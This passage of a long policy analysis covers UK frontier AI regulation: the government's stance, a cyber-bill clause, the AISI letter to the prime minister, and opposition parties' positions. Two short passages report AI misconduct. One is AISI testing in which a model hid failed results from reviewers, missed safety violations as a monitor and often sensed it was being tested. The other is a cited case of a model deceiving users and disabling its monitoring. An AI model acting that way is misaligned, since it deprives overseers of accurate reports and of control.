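In a written statement to Parliament that day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan also told MPs that the government could not "rely solely" on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and said he would look at using a cyber-security bill already before Parliament. Meanwhile, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the safety practices it thought developers most urgently needed in *Towards technical best practice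 for frontier AI development* (2026), but said it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hoped that companies would help to write good practice, which could later become formal technical standards.

### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

Narayan had argued at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. His reasons, as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, were that Britain lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it "illegal to develop a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture", the design behind today's leading language models. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

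The legal part of the argument has some basis, since British law has no copyright exception for training commercial models. But John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A company may train a model on material it owns or has licensed. Buyers thought the minister was really describing how hard and expensive it would be to license enough data to train a frontier model.

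Breaking copyright law in this way is also unlikely to be a crime. The owners of the copied works would usually have to sue, and a developer with enough money might take that risk or settle. Under a true ban, the state could stop the project even if no author complained.

The claim is weaker still for models built abroad. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which develops an image generator. Getty first alleged that Stability had infringed copyright by training on Getty's pictures, but dropped this allegation after accepting there was no evidence the training took place in Britain. Frontier developers can likewise train models abroad and sell access to British customers.

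Copyright is a poor safety rule because it does not distinguish harmless models from dangerous ones. A developer that reached a deal with every author and publisher could train its model lawfully, but the model would be no safer. Labour had also been trying to remove both obstacles Narayan described, through its AI growth zones and its proposed copyright exception. His argument helps to explain why a company might train its largest models elsewhere, but ministers could hardly rely on those obstacles for protection against superintelligence. Within weeks, Narayan told an audience at Imperial that the world was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence".

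### New powers in a cyber-security bill

A week after the Imperial speech, ministers used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to ask Parliament for legal powers that would extend to AI developers. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and also covers data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and it would raise the fines for breaking the rules.

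Ministers tabled the new clause on 19 October. They presented it as a way to learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, described much broader powers in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On her reading, the government could inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to test their own models and sanction any that did not comply.

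The clause would reach developers through their customers. If an energy company relies on an AI model to help run its network, Smith thinks the model and its developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier, even if the developer is in California or Beijing. The same could apply to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt. That may be hard to enforce, since the developer may not know that a British energy company is using the model.

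If Smith is right about the powers, the clause is the nearest the government has come to the binding rules in Labour's manifesto. Compulsory testing was also central to the bill that Peter Kyle had planned. But this law is about cyber security, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not obviously fall under it unless an essential service depended on that model. By then the developer would already have released the model, whereas the manifesto promised safe development as well as safe use.

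Much also depends on rules that ministers have yet to write. Telecompaper reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Ministers make secondary legislation under powers in an Act, and Parliament can usually accept or reject it but not amend it. Developers will not know exactly what they must do until those rules appear, and a future government could make very mild ones.

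Smith objected that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause. Ministers added it at the last stage when members could make substantial changes, and she expected only one real chance to debate it, on 26 October. Her complaint is fair given how broad the powers are, especially as Labour had never published its promised consultation on frontier AI rules.

Her other objection was that Britain could lose access to the best models, nearly all of which come from the United States or China, if it regulated AI. She cited research by GovAI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. A frontier AI law cannot have caused the British delays, because Britain did not have one. The EU has such a law, but its figure is only 4 percentage points higher, and other European rules probably account for some of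 the difference. On this evidence, binding rules seem to have only a modest effect on access, though even one delay could be serious if the model was the best at finding security flaws.

The Commons considered changes made by the Lords on 24 November (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)). By early December the bill had still not become law, and ministers had promised a further amendment committing them to review whether the new rules should cover the government's own services. They had reason to, because hackers had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions.

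### The letter and the Liaison Committee

On Sunday 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They said this might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They believed that AI could come to advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed that they "remain highly uncertain".

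*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the letter and includes figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares.

Faster progress would matter less if developers could reliably control their models. The directors knew of no way to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026), and saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would work on more capable systems.

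AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra show why using AI to supervise AI is risky. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. That rose to 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs, so its behaviour in tests may not predict how it behaves elsewhere.

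Burnham read parts of the letter aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. According to the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he called for "a new conversation about AI" and said that humans had to stay in control of it. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. That is a very large increase for a single month, though some of it may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

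He then proposed four principles, which his office called guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets them out, and they appear below beside the duties developers already had in Britain.

| Guardrail | What Burnham wants | Developers' position in Britain, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | No specific legal duty |
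| Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Voluntary promises to publish safety frameworks |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check that developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies | Voluntary testing by AISI, with some compulsory testing possible under the cyber bill |
| AI for good | Models serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors | Laws against particular misuses, such as sexually explicit deepfakes |

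Burnham wants G20 members to agree to these principles in a "Manchester Compact" at the summit Britain will host in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). AISI was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

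He also announced that he would chair a cabinet committee on AI. This partly makes up for the loss of a technology department, because it gives the prime minister a regular role in settling disagreements between departments. His office said the Budget had provided £500 million on top of the £200 million from the last spending review. The new money is for AI-powered cyber defences, protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and testing frontier models, so much of it may not go to AISI.

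Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the four principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its work. Burnham replied that leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him that governments needed to intervene. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend. Their support is useful to him, but a company that wants governments to act could still object to an inspector reading its confidential research.

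The government's tone had changed a great deal in two months, but its policy on legislation had changed much less. Narayan, who had complained of doomerism in October, advised people on 2 December to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026). Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). He conceded that the cyber bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, and gave no timetable for a bill that would.

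### Should Britain wait for other countries?

Liz Kendall, the former technology secretary, made one of the clearest arguments for acting internationally in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, hours before Burnham gave evidence. She pointed out that the most powerful models are in the United States and China. She did not think British legislation alone could deal with the worst dangers, because an AI system built in another country could still kill people in Britain. Narayan had made a similar point at Imperial, saying that capable models now spread openly across borders.

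Both are right that a British law would not be enough. Parliament could ban a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but it could not stop the company from training that model in Texas, or stop criminals abroad from using it to attack British hospitals. An agreement that included the United States and China would cover far more of the danger. Companies would not have to follow different rules in each country, and Britain would be less exposed to American retaliation than if it acted alone.

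This argument does not justify delaying the law, however. The G20 cannot fine or inspect companies. Unless the compact were purely voluntary, each country would need its own law to enforce it, and Britain would still have to write the bill that Labour has been postponing since 2024. Ministers could consult on a draft during 2027 and revise it to fit whatever the summit agreed.

Waiting for the summit also leaves little time to legislate. Parliament must dissolve by early July 2029, about 19 months after the Manchester summit. If an AI bill took 14 months to become law, as the Employment Rights Bill did, ministers would have about five months to consult on it and write it. An early election in 2029 would remove most of that time. Burnham has accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit, according to Business Quarter, but he did not say that Britain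 would do so by law.

The summit may fail, too. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico article, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and disagreements within the British government. Earlier summits produced no binding rules. China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but it obliged nobody to legislate, and in Paris in 2025 Britain was one of two countries that refused to sign the summit's declaration.

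A domestic law could help Burnham in these negotiations. He is asking other governments to accept independent checks on developers that Britain does not require. His second and third guardrails closely resemble the statutory code on testing that Labour promised in February 2024. A working British law would show that such checks are practical and give other countries a text to copy. It would also give AISI a right to see models, which would be valuable if more companies did what Anthropic reportedly did in September.

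How much influence Britain would gain is uncertain. The Climate Change Act of 2008 made Britain the first country to set itself legally binding long-term limits on emissions, and ministers hoped this would help them persuade others, but the Copenhagen climate summit the following year ended without a binding treaty. AI developers may also find it easier to go without British customers for a while than Britain would to go without their models. American officials can close off access too, as the Trump administration showed when it decided to cut off Fable.

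But the government has weakened its case for waiting. If Smith has described the October clause correctly, ministers believe a British law can reach foreign developers whose models British essential services use. That makes it harder for them to argue that national law cannot reach these companies, though they can still argue that the clause is enough for now or that wider powers would be unwise.

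Others in the Labour movement want the government to go further or faster. Ritchie, who thinks an AI bill would win votes, also argues that the case for one has become much stronger since 2024. Labour's 2024 promise rested largely on abilities AI might one day have. By the summer of 2026, the chancellor had told banks to prepare for a major security event because of the security flaws Mythos found.

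Kendall's disagreement with Burnham is about priorities and speed. She wrote that AI had not been a top priority for the government so far and that ministers could not wait until November 2027 to make significant progress. In her view, one AI minister could not lead the necessary change alone, "especially when there is no longer a dedicated department". She wanted a named AI minister in every department and far more public money for British AI companies, to give Britain more bargaining power. She also thought AI's effect on jobs was arguably more pressing than the risk to humanity's survival.

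## The opposition and smaller parties since 2024

The Liberal Democrats have asked for an AI bill more clearly than any of the other larger parties outside government. The Greens want strong regulation and a global body to oversee AI development. The Conservatives, who founded AISI, now talk more about growth and defence than about new duties for frontier developers. Reform UK's position on those developers is hard to establish.

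PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026), published on 4 December 2026, four days after Andy Burnham warned MPs of a tipping point, examined how the parties divide. Much of the evidence is older. Several parties took part in a 90-minute debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2025), in Westminster Hall, a second Commons chamber where MPs debate but do not vote. Ben Spencer spoke for the Conservatives and Victoria Collins for the Liberal Democrats, so their speeches carry their parties' authority. Backbenchers had about three minutes each and spoke for themselves. No Reform, Green or SNP MP took part, but each of those parties had fewer than ten MPs, so their absence is weak evidence of indifference.

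### The Conservatives

Kemi Badenoch told a conference in Westminster on 6 July 2026 that Britain must not overregulate to the point where companies "don't even come here in the first place" (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). The article's headline turned this into a warning that AI firms "won't come here". Badenoch compared AI to the internet in the early to mid-1990s and wanted Britain to be "ahead of the pack" in developing it. She added, "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it." She seems to have meant that no country could now stop AI from spreading, not that AI systems would escape human control.

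Much of her case concerned problems that repealing or blocking an AI bill would not affect. She said Britain would not get data centres while its industrial energy cost four times as much as America's, and she wanted London's capital markets to work better for growing companies.

Investment figures published that week also seemed inconsistent with her warning. According to Koopman, British AI companies raised a record $12.6 billion in the first half of 2026, almost three-quarters of all venture capital invested in UK start-ups. Labour had not withdrawn its promise of binding regulation, so the promise alone had evidently not driven investors away. But they may have assumed Labour would never keep it, in which case the figures are no guide to how they would react to an actual law.

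If a law applied to every company selling a frontier model in Britain, a developer that moved from London to California would still be covered unless it stopped selling to British customers. Badenoch's argument is therefore stronger against rules that apply to companies based in Britain, or that burden start-ups, than against Labour's pledge to regulate a handful of mostly foreign developers.

In the December debate, Spencer, a shadow technology minister, quoted Labour's manifesto promise, accused ministers of being "completely inconsistent" about it, and said the uncertainty was damaging public confidence and investment. A speaker in Parliament on 8 January 2026, apparently a Conservative, made the same complaint, saying companies were having to prepare for potentially heavy-handed measures while being left "in a state of flux", according to Westminster Brief.

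Spencer did not say whether he wanted ministers to end that uncertainty by passing a bill or by permanently ruling one out. He warned against copying the EU's approach and accepted that AI regulation was "far from straightforward", but he proposed no alternative duties for frontier developers. This lets the party criticise Labour for breaking its promise without having to support the policy itself.

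He was more specific about harms that had already appeared. He welcomed action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and wanted ministers to close any gaps in the Online Safety Act that left some chatbots unregulated. He raised political deepfakes and called for a plan to retrain workers whose jobs would change most. He also asked what ministers were doing to give British AI companies lawful access to good training data.

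Conservative peers supplied many of the votes in May 2025 for Beeban Kidron's copyright amendment, which sought to place a legal duty on AI developers to disclose information. The party therefore has no fixed objection to legal disclosure requirements. But opposition parties also have an incentive to defeat the government, so the vote does not guarantee that Conservatives would support compulsory safety testing.

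Alan Mak, Badenoch's first shadow technology secretary, took a position closer to hers. He argued on ConservativeHome, a website for party supporters, that Britain would become a technology superpower by avoiding over-regulation and adopting new technologies quickly. Julia Lopez replaced him in July 2025.

### What has changed since Sunak

Rishi Sunak said in 2023 that, in the most extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. In 2025, Spencer acknowledged that other MPs had spoken about existential risk, but immediately turned to defence. He said that AI "must always be the agent and never the principal", meaning that it should act for people rather than in their place, but he did not say how the law should ensure this.

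The Conservatives' attitude to international agreement has changed more. Sunak invited China to the Bletchley Park summit, whereas Spencer called the idea that hostile states would observe international AI protocols "naive at best and dangerous at worst". He wanted Britain and its allies to be able to counter AI systems built by countries that ignore the rules, and expected AI to become vital for detecting cyber and biological threats.

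Spencer is right that a country might sign an agreement and secretly break it. But governments have made arms agreements with rivals they did not trust, by including inspections and other ways of catching cheats. His objection is a good reason to insist on verification, but it does not show that negotiating is pointless. A country can also build defences while having binding rules at home, since a dangerous model can come from a friendly company as well as a hostile state.

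Sunak's ministers wrote in February 2024 that every country would eventually need binding rules, and listed the conditions for introducing them. Neither Badenoch nor Spencer repeated that commitment in their speeches. Some of the conditions look easier to meet now, because AISI has experience of testing models and a leading developer has reportedly withheld one. A Conservative who still believed in the 2024 policy could argue that it is now time to legislate.

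Conservative peers differ on AI regulation. Mark Harper pressed ministers in June 2026 on why they had changed their approach. In Lords questions on superintelligence on 3 February 2026, the government whip Lord Leong said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Conservative peer Lord Ranger welcomed the government's proportionate approach. He expected general AI later, between 2040 and 2045, if it arrived at all (Westminster Brief, 2026). Waiting to legislate seems much safer on Ranger's timetable than on the one Leong mentioned, under which such systems would arrive less than a year after the last possible date for the next election.

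Sunak's opponents now cite his record on AI safety. In the December debate, the independent MP Shockat Adam used Sunak's warning about AI companies marking their own homework to argue for a comprehensive AI bill. Burnham credited Sunak with founding AISI and called the institute "a global asset", according to the transcript published by Byrne. Spencer claimed the summit and the institute as Conservative achievements but did not ask for the institute to have more power.

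### Reform UK

Reform UK's 2024 manifesto did not mention AI, and it is hard to find a later statement of what the party would do about frontier developers or whether it takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Its clearest technology policy is to repeal the Online Safety Act, which requires online platforms to deal with illegal and harmful content. Nigel Farage and Zia Yusuf, a senior colleague, promised the repeal in July 2025, arguing that the act threatened free speech.

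Repealing the Online Safety Act, as Reform UK has promised, would affect AI as well as social media. Labour ministers name the Act as one of the laws that already cover AI, and both the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats want to know whether it covers enough chatbots. Unless Reform replaced it, Britain would have fewer rules for AI. But the promise does not show where Reform stands on frontier regulation, because someone can oppose the state's policing of online speech and still want it to test whether a model helps people build weapons.

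Reform UK is comfortable with using AI in government. In June 2025 it set up a team to look for waste in the councils it controlled, and said the team would use AI. The team was modelled on Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation in Washington.

Farage's friendship with Donald Trump might suggest that he favours light regulation. JD Vance attacked European rules at the Paris summit in 2025, and IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026) reported on 17 September that the president had rejected warnings that AI could threaten humanity. By contrast, Louise Haigh, a minister in Burnham's government, was preparing to tell the Trades Union Congress that governments should listen to the experts.

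The American right, however, has no single AI policy for Reform to copy. Musk backed that month's call for a slowdown in AI development, but he is not a dependable ally for Farage, whom he wanted Reform to replace as leader in January 2025. Trump's language has also varied. When Burnham spoke to MPs in November about the lack of guardrails on AI, he attributed the word "guardrails" to President Trump.

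Reform's voters give the party some reason to disagree with the president. People on the British right are nearly as likely as those on the left to find AI laws reassuring, and a majority of Reform supporters in Daniel Stone's survey wanted to rein in billionaires. Reform already campaigns against remote elites and could easily include the heads of AI companies among them.

Reform UK would find a new AI regulator harder to justify to its supporters than a law making developers liable in court for damage their models cause. The party wants fewer laws on business, and supporters who distrust the state might see a regulator as more bureaucracy. Liability is a popular measure, and although it would also need a law, it would not need a large new public body. Reform has shown no sign yet of considering it.

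### The Liberal Democrats

Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson, asked ministers in December 2025 when the AI bill would come to Parliament and told them "we really need it". She also proposed an international AI safety agency, possibly based in Britain, and a digital bill of rights with standards that could adapt as technology changed.

Her main argument was that good rules would help the economy as well as protect people, because businesses had told her they could not buy or use technology they did not trust. This is almost the reverse of Badenoch's argument, but each could be right about different companies. A bank choosing an AI tool benefits if someone has tested it, while the developer selling it has to pay for the test or wait for the result.

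Collins spent most of her speech on harms people were already experiencing. She described people who became emotionally dependent on chatbots or asked them about suicide, and said that AI scams had cost Britons £1 billion in the first three months of 2025. She also worried that fake images and stories were making people doubt genuine news, and asked what ministers were doing about labels and watermarks for AI content. She mentioned superintelligence only as one of the subjects she had not had time to discuss.

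A law on frontier developers could deal with some of these harms, since companies such as OpenAI build both the most powerful models and the most popular chatbots. It would do less about fraudsters using cheap voice-cloning tools. Collins did not say which companies her bill would cover or what it would require of them. Her party is firmer about the need for legislation than about what it should contain, as it was in its 2024 manifesto.

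Collins was more open to aligning with the EU's rules than Spencer was. When the Labour MP Sarah Russell asked whether Britain should look closely at those rules and consider aligning with them, Collins answered "Absolutely", then talked about global cooperation. EU law already places duties on developers of the most capable models, so following it would settle much of what the Liberal Democrats have left open.

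Her colleague Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat backbencher, was more doubtful in the same debate. He questioned whether anyone could regulate a technology at all, and said it was like regulating a wheel instead of a car. He thought most of the harms MPs had described were old ones that AI made quicker and easier, and he wanted rules to focus on how people used AI. Kanishka Narayan, replying for the government, endorsed Wrigley's distinction and used it to defend regulation at the point of use.

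Tyres must meet their own safety standards before anyone fits them to a car, so the comparison supports Wrigley less than it seems to. He also pointed out that AI can give different answers to the same question, so testers cannot simply compare its output with an expected result. If testing is that difficult, a hospital or small firm would struggle to do it alone, which strengthens the case for making the developer do more of it.

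On 9 September 2026, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, used one of the few questions he gets each week at Prime Minister's Questions to ask Burnham about the threat from AI. An Anthropic researcher's warning about humanity's survival was in the news that day. Davey's choice of question suggests the Liberal Democrats now see loss of control as a mainstream political issue, though their detailed proposals still deal mostly with more immediate dangers.

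### The Greens

The Green Party adopted a policy on AI at its October 2023 conference. North Lancs Green Party's *Councillor Jack Lenox's AI motion passes at Green Party Conference* (2023) reported that Lenox, who helped write the policy, was alarmed by AI's effect on jobs and on people's ownership of their creative work. The party's 2024 manifesto had similar priorities.

On 10 September 2026, *Green Party plan to curb tech giants* (Brown, 2026) reported the Greens' five-point plan to limit the power of technology companies. The party's science and technology working group had already been drafting the plan, but the Greens brought the announcement forward because of that week's warnings from the AI industry. A party source told Sky News that they wanted to make the government recognise the urgency. Party insiders also hoped technology would be the next big issue on which they could put pressure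 on the government, after what they regarded as a success in pushing it to ban trade with illegal Israeli settlements.

The table lists each proposal, as described in the version of the report that Radio Royal carried, and its likely effect on a company that builds frontier models.

| Green proposal, September 2026 | Likely effect on a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| A worldwide body to oversee and regulate AI development | Potentially large, if governments gave the body real powers |
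| A legal ban on weapons that find and attack targets without human intervention | None, unless it supplies such weapons |
| Public funding for AI "for the public good" | None directly |
| Protections for workers that keep key decisions in human hands | Small, since employers would have to comply |
| A plan to build British AI infrastructure and end reliance on American technology | Fewer British customers, but no safety duty |

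Only the worldwide body proposed in the Green plan deals directly with the danger that prompted the announcement, and Britain cannot create that body alone. Siân Berry, the Green MP leading on the plan, also called for "strong regulation of AI" with safeguards against harmful uses and proper democratic accountability, but she did not list the duties a British law would impose.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, agreed with the Greens' call for regulation but dismissed their plan as "a hodge-podge of buzzwords and meaningless phrases". She asked whether the regulation was meant to protect copyright, require security assessments, or protect people's likenesses. Her complaint is fair about the Greens' domestic rules but less so about the weapons ban, which is quite specific. Her own party's manifesto had also left the purpose of regulation unclear.

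The Greens' plan to end Britain's reliance on American technology would require more computing power in Britain, and therefore more data centres. But the party had recently called for a freeze on approving new data centres because of the energy and water they use. It could reconcile the two positions by allowing only publicly useful centres that run on clean power, but when it announced the plan, it had not explained this or how it would pay for the plan.

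The promise of independence from American companies suits the Green Party's supporters. In Stone's survey, Green voters became much keener on British AI when the question mentioned relying on the United States. They may care more about who owns the technology than about how developers test it. Judging by the balance of the five points, the party may too.

### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

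In its 2024 manifesto, the SNP called for ethical use of AI in public services. The SNP-led Scottish Government had used similar language in its 2021 AI strategy. Both documents are about how public bodies use AI. The SNP's position on binding rules for frontier developers, or on the risk of extinction, is unclear.

Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake made the most radical proposal of any MP in the December debate, backing a global ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and people have some democratic control over it. He cited tests by the AI safety company Apollo Research in which an OpenAI model tried to deceive users and switch off the mechanisms monitoring it. Lake thought competition between companies was taking decisions about civilisation out of voters' hands.

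Lake said a prohibition would be effective only if it included the United States and China, and that Britain should use the convening power it had shown in 2023 to bring them together. He complained that later summits had put economic benefits first. Burnham's plan for the G20, announced nine months later, has a similar method but a different aim. Burnham wants developers to keep AI under control as they build it, whereas Lake would stop them from building superintelligence until they could show that control was possible.

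Ben Lake is one of four Plaid Cymru MPs, so his speech counts for more than a backbencher's would in a large party. But it does not make a ban Plaid policy, and the party's 2024 manifesto had nothing on AI.

The DUP's Jim Shannon was the only speaker from a Northern Irish party. He admitted that he knew very little about the technology and described problems his constituents had brought to him, such as scam messages and criminals who clone a relative's voice to ask for emergency money. He also worried about job losses and pupils letting AI do their thinking. He wanted a balance between benefits and risks but did not say whether it should include binding rules for developers, although his party's manifesto had asked for stronger regulation to protect democracy. Sinn Féin, which won more seats than any other Northern Irish party in 2024, does not take part in Commons debates because its MPs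 do not take their seats.

### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham had signalled in September that he was open to working with other parties on AI, saying that colleagues "on all sides of the House" could join the discussion. His announcement of 30 November gave those parties something definite to support or oppose, but news reports from that afternoon give little indication of their views. The Prime Minister's Office published the statement at 3.14 pm, and Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reported it 35 minutes later without a response from any opposition party.

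Their earlier positions suggest where they might agree with him. Collins's AI safety agency could carry out the independent checks in his third guardrail, and the Greens' worldwide body would go further by also regulating developers. Both parties could accept his principles and still criticise him for putting off a British law.

The Conservatives would find the plan harder to welcome. Spencer had already rejected the idea that hostile states would follow international protocols, and Burnham's compact depends on countries such as China honouring it. But opposing an international agreement on AI safety in principle would mean disowning Sunak's best-known work on AI. The stronger cyber defences Burnham announced at the same time would suit the Conservatives' emphasis on security.

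### Where the parties divide

The table summarises what each party or its speakers have said since the 2024 election. "None found" means that no clear statement was found, though the party may have made one.

| Party and main voices | Loss of control or extinction | Binding rules on frontier developers | Greatest stated worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives: Kemi Badenoch, Ben Spencer | Acknowledged, but given less weight than hostile states | No commitment, and opposed to the EU's approach | Losing companies and falling behind in defence |
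| Reform UK: Nigel Farage, Zia Yusuf | None found | None found | Limits on free speech online |
| Liberal Democrats: Ed Davey, Victoria Collins | Raised by Davey, marginal in Collins's speech | Want an AI bill, with duties unspecified | Loss of trust, chatbots and fraud |
| Greens: Siân Berry | Prompted them to publish their plan early | Want "strong regulation", with duties unspecified | Power of technology companies |
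| SNP | None found | None found | None found |
| Plaid Cymru: Ben Lake | A real risk, in Lake's view | Lake backs a global ban on superintelligence | Companies racing without democratic control |
| DUP: Jim Shannon | None found | No clear commitment since its manifesto | Scams, jobs and children's learning |

Much of the difference between these parties follows the left-right divide. The Liberal Democrats, the Greens and Lake want governments to do more, while Badenoch wants them to avoid doing too much. The DUP's manifesto is an exception on the right. The parties are also further apart than the public, since people on the left and right differ only slightly on whether laws would make them more comfortable with AI. Few leading politicians speak for right-leaning voters who want stricter rules.

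Being in government also affects a party's position on AI regulation. Labour promised compulsory testing in opposition but delayed it in office, where it had to worry about American retaliation and investment. The Liberal Democrats and Greens can demand a bill without facing either problem. Opposition has not made every party keener on regulation, though, as the Conservatives have become less keen since 2024.

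Disagreements within parties are mostly about method. Collins and Wrigley both want protection from AI's harms, but Collins wants an AI bill and Wrigley doubts that a technology can be regulated. Labour has a similar split. Its backbencher Anneliese Dodds asked for compulsory tests of frontier models before release in the December debate, while Narayan defended the present system. According to Stan, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, which goes well beyond the government's position.

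Opposition parties have the most influence over frontier AI policy in the House of Lords, where the government has no majority. Conservative and Liberal Democrat peers defeated ministers easily when they voted together on copyright, and they could also pass a clause on testing frontier AI if their leaders agreed on one. The Commons would probably remove the clause, as it removed Kidron's on copyright. But if the next election left no party with a majority, a government that needed Liberal Democrat votes might have to accept an AI bill in return.

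## Backbenchers, committees and campaigners

Since 2023, much of the pressure for an AI law has come from backbenchers, committees and campaigners, who could not pass one on their own. A Conservative peer wrote a general AI bill, a campaign group recruited MPs and peers to warn about superintelligence, and in 2026 two select committees asked for legislation. By early December 2026, they had secured debates and public answers from ministers, but not a dedicated government bill.

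### Lord Holmes's bill

Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023, three weeks after the Bletchley Park summit (Brown, 2023, *Private Members’ Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*).

The bill would have set up an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators. The authority would have checked that each regulator was taking AI into account, looked for harms that none of them covered, and reviewed whether laws on product safety, privacy and consumer protection were still adequate. Holmes wanted this work set out in an Act of Parliament. The Conservative white paper had given some of it to a central team in government, which ministers could reorganise or close at will.

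Holmes also proposed that every business developing, deploying or using AI should have an AI officer to make sure it did so safely and without discrimination, and should let accredited auditors examine its systems. Anyone training a model would have had to give the authority a record of the data and creative work they had taken from others. He left the penalties to later regulations.

His bill was broader than Labour's 2024 pledge but less demanding of the most powerful developers. On its face, a hairdresser with a booking chatbot would have needed an AI officer, but the bill itself gave nobody the power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

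The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but Parliament dissolved for the general election before the Commons could debate it. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only that first reading, although the session ran for almost 14 more months.

In the next session, Holmes opened a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, calling for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now", according to Parallel Parliament. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, said members' briefings seemed to come from two directions, one of them the technology sector. The minister mainly answered that existing regulators know their own sectors best. This was a weak argument against Holmes, because the authority he proposed would have worked through those regulators.

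### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, which paid for the polls on banning superintelligence, asks parliamentarians for individual meetings. Its staff explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction and invite each member to support a public statement. By May 2025 they had briefed more than 70 members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures.

Andrea Miotti, the group's founder and chief executive, said that most lawmakers "still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. If he is right, a campaigner's briefing may be the first account of the subject an MP hears, and perhaps the only one they hear before deciding whether to sign. A signature is therefore better evidence that the briefing persuaded the MP than that the MP has weighed the opposing case.

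That doubt applies less to some of the signatories. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, including Viscount Camrose, who was AI minister when the Conservative government thought a law premature, and Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary. By the summer of 2026 it had over 125, according to Sobel, a Labour MP who had joined. They include members of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These bodies have more than 1,500 members in total, so fewer than one in ten had signed.

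Supporters of the statement recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and back binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Labour promised something close to the second part in 2024, so a Labour MP could sign up to that part without going beyond the party's manifesto. Calling for a ban goes further. In the Lords on 8 January 2026, a peer asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it (Hansard, 2026). Woolley's public petition, *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, calls for both a ban and an agreed safe path for developing advanced AI.

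It is unclear who funds ControlAI. Its funding matters more than that of a group that only collects signatures, because ControlAI also writes legislation for MPs to propose. It published one example, the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Alex Sobel promoted in *The Telegraph* as a defence against attacks on critical infrastructure.

### What Sobel's bill would ban

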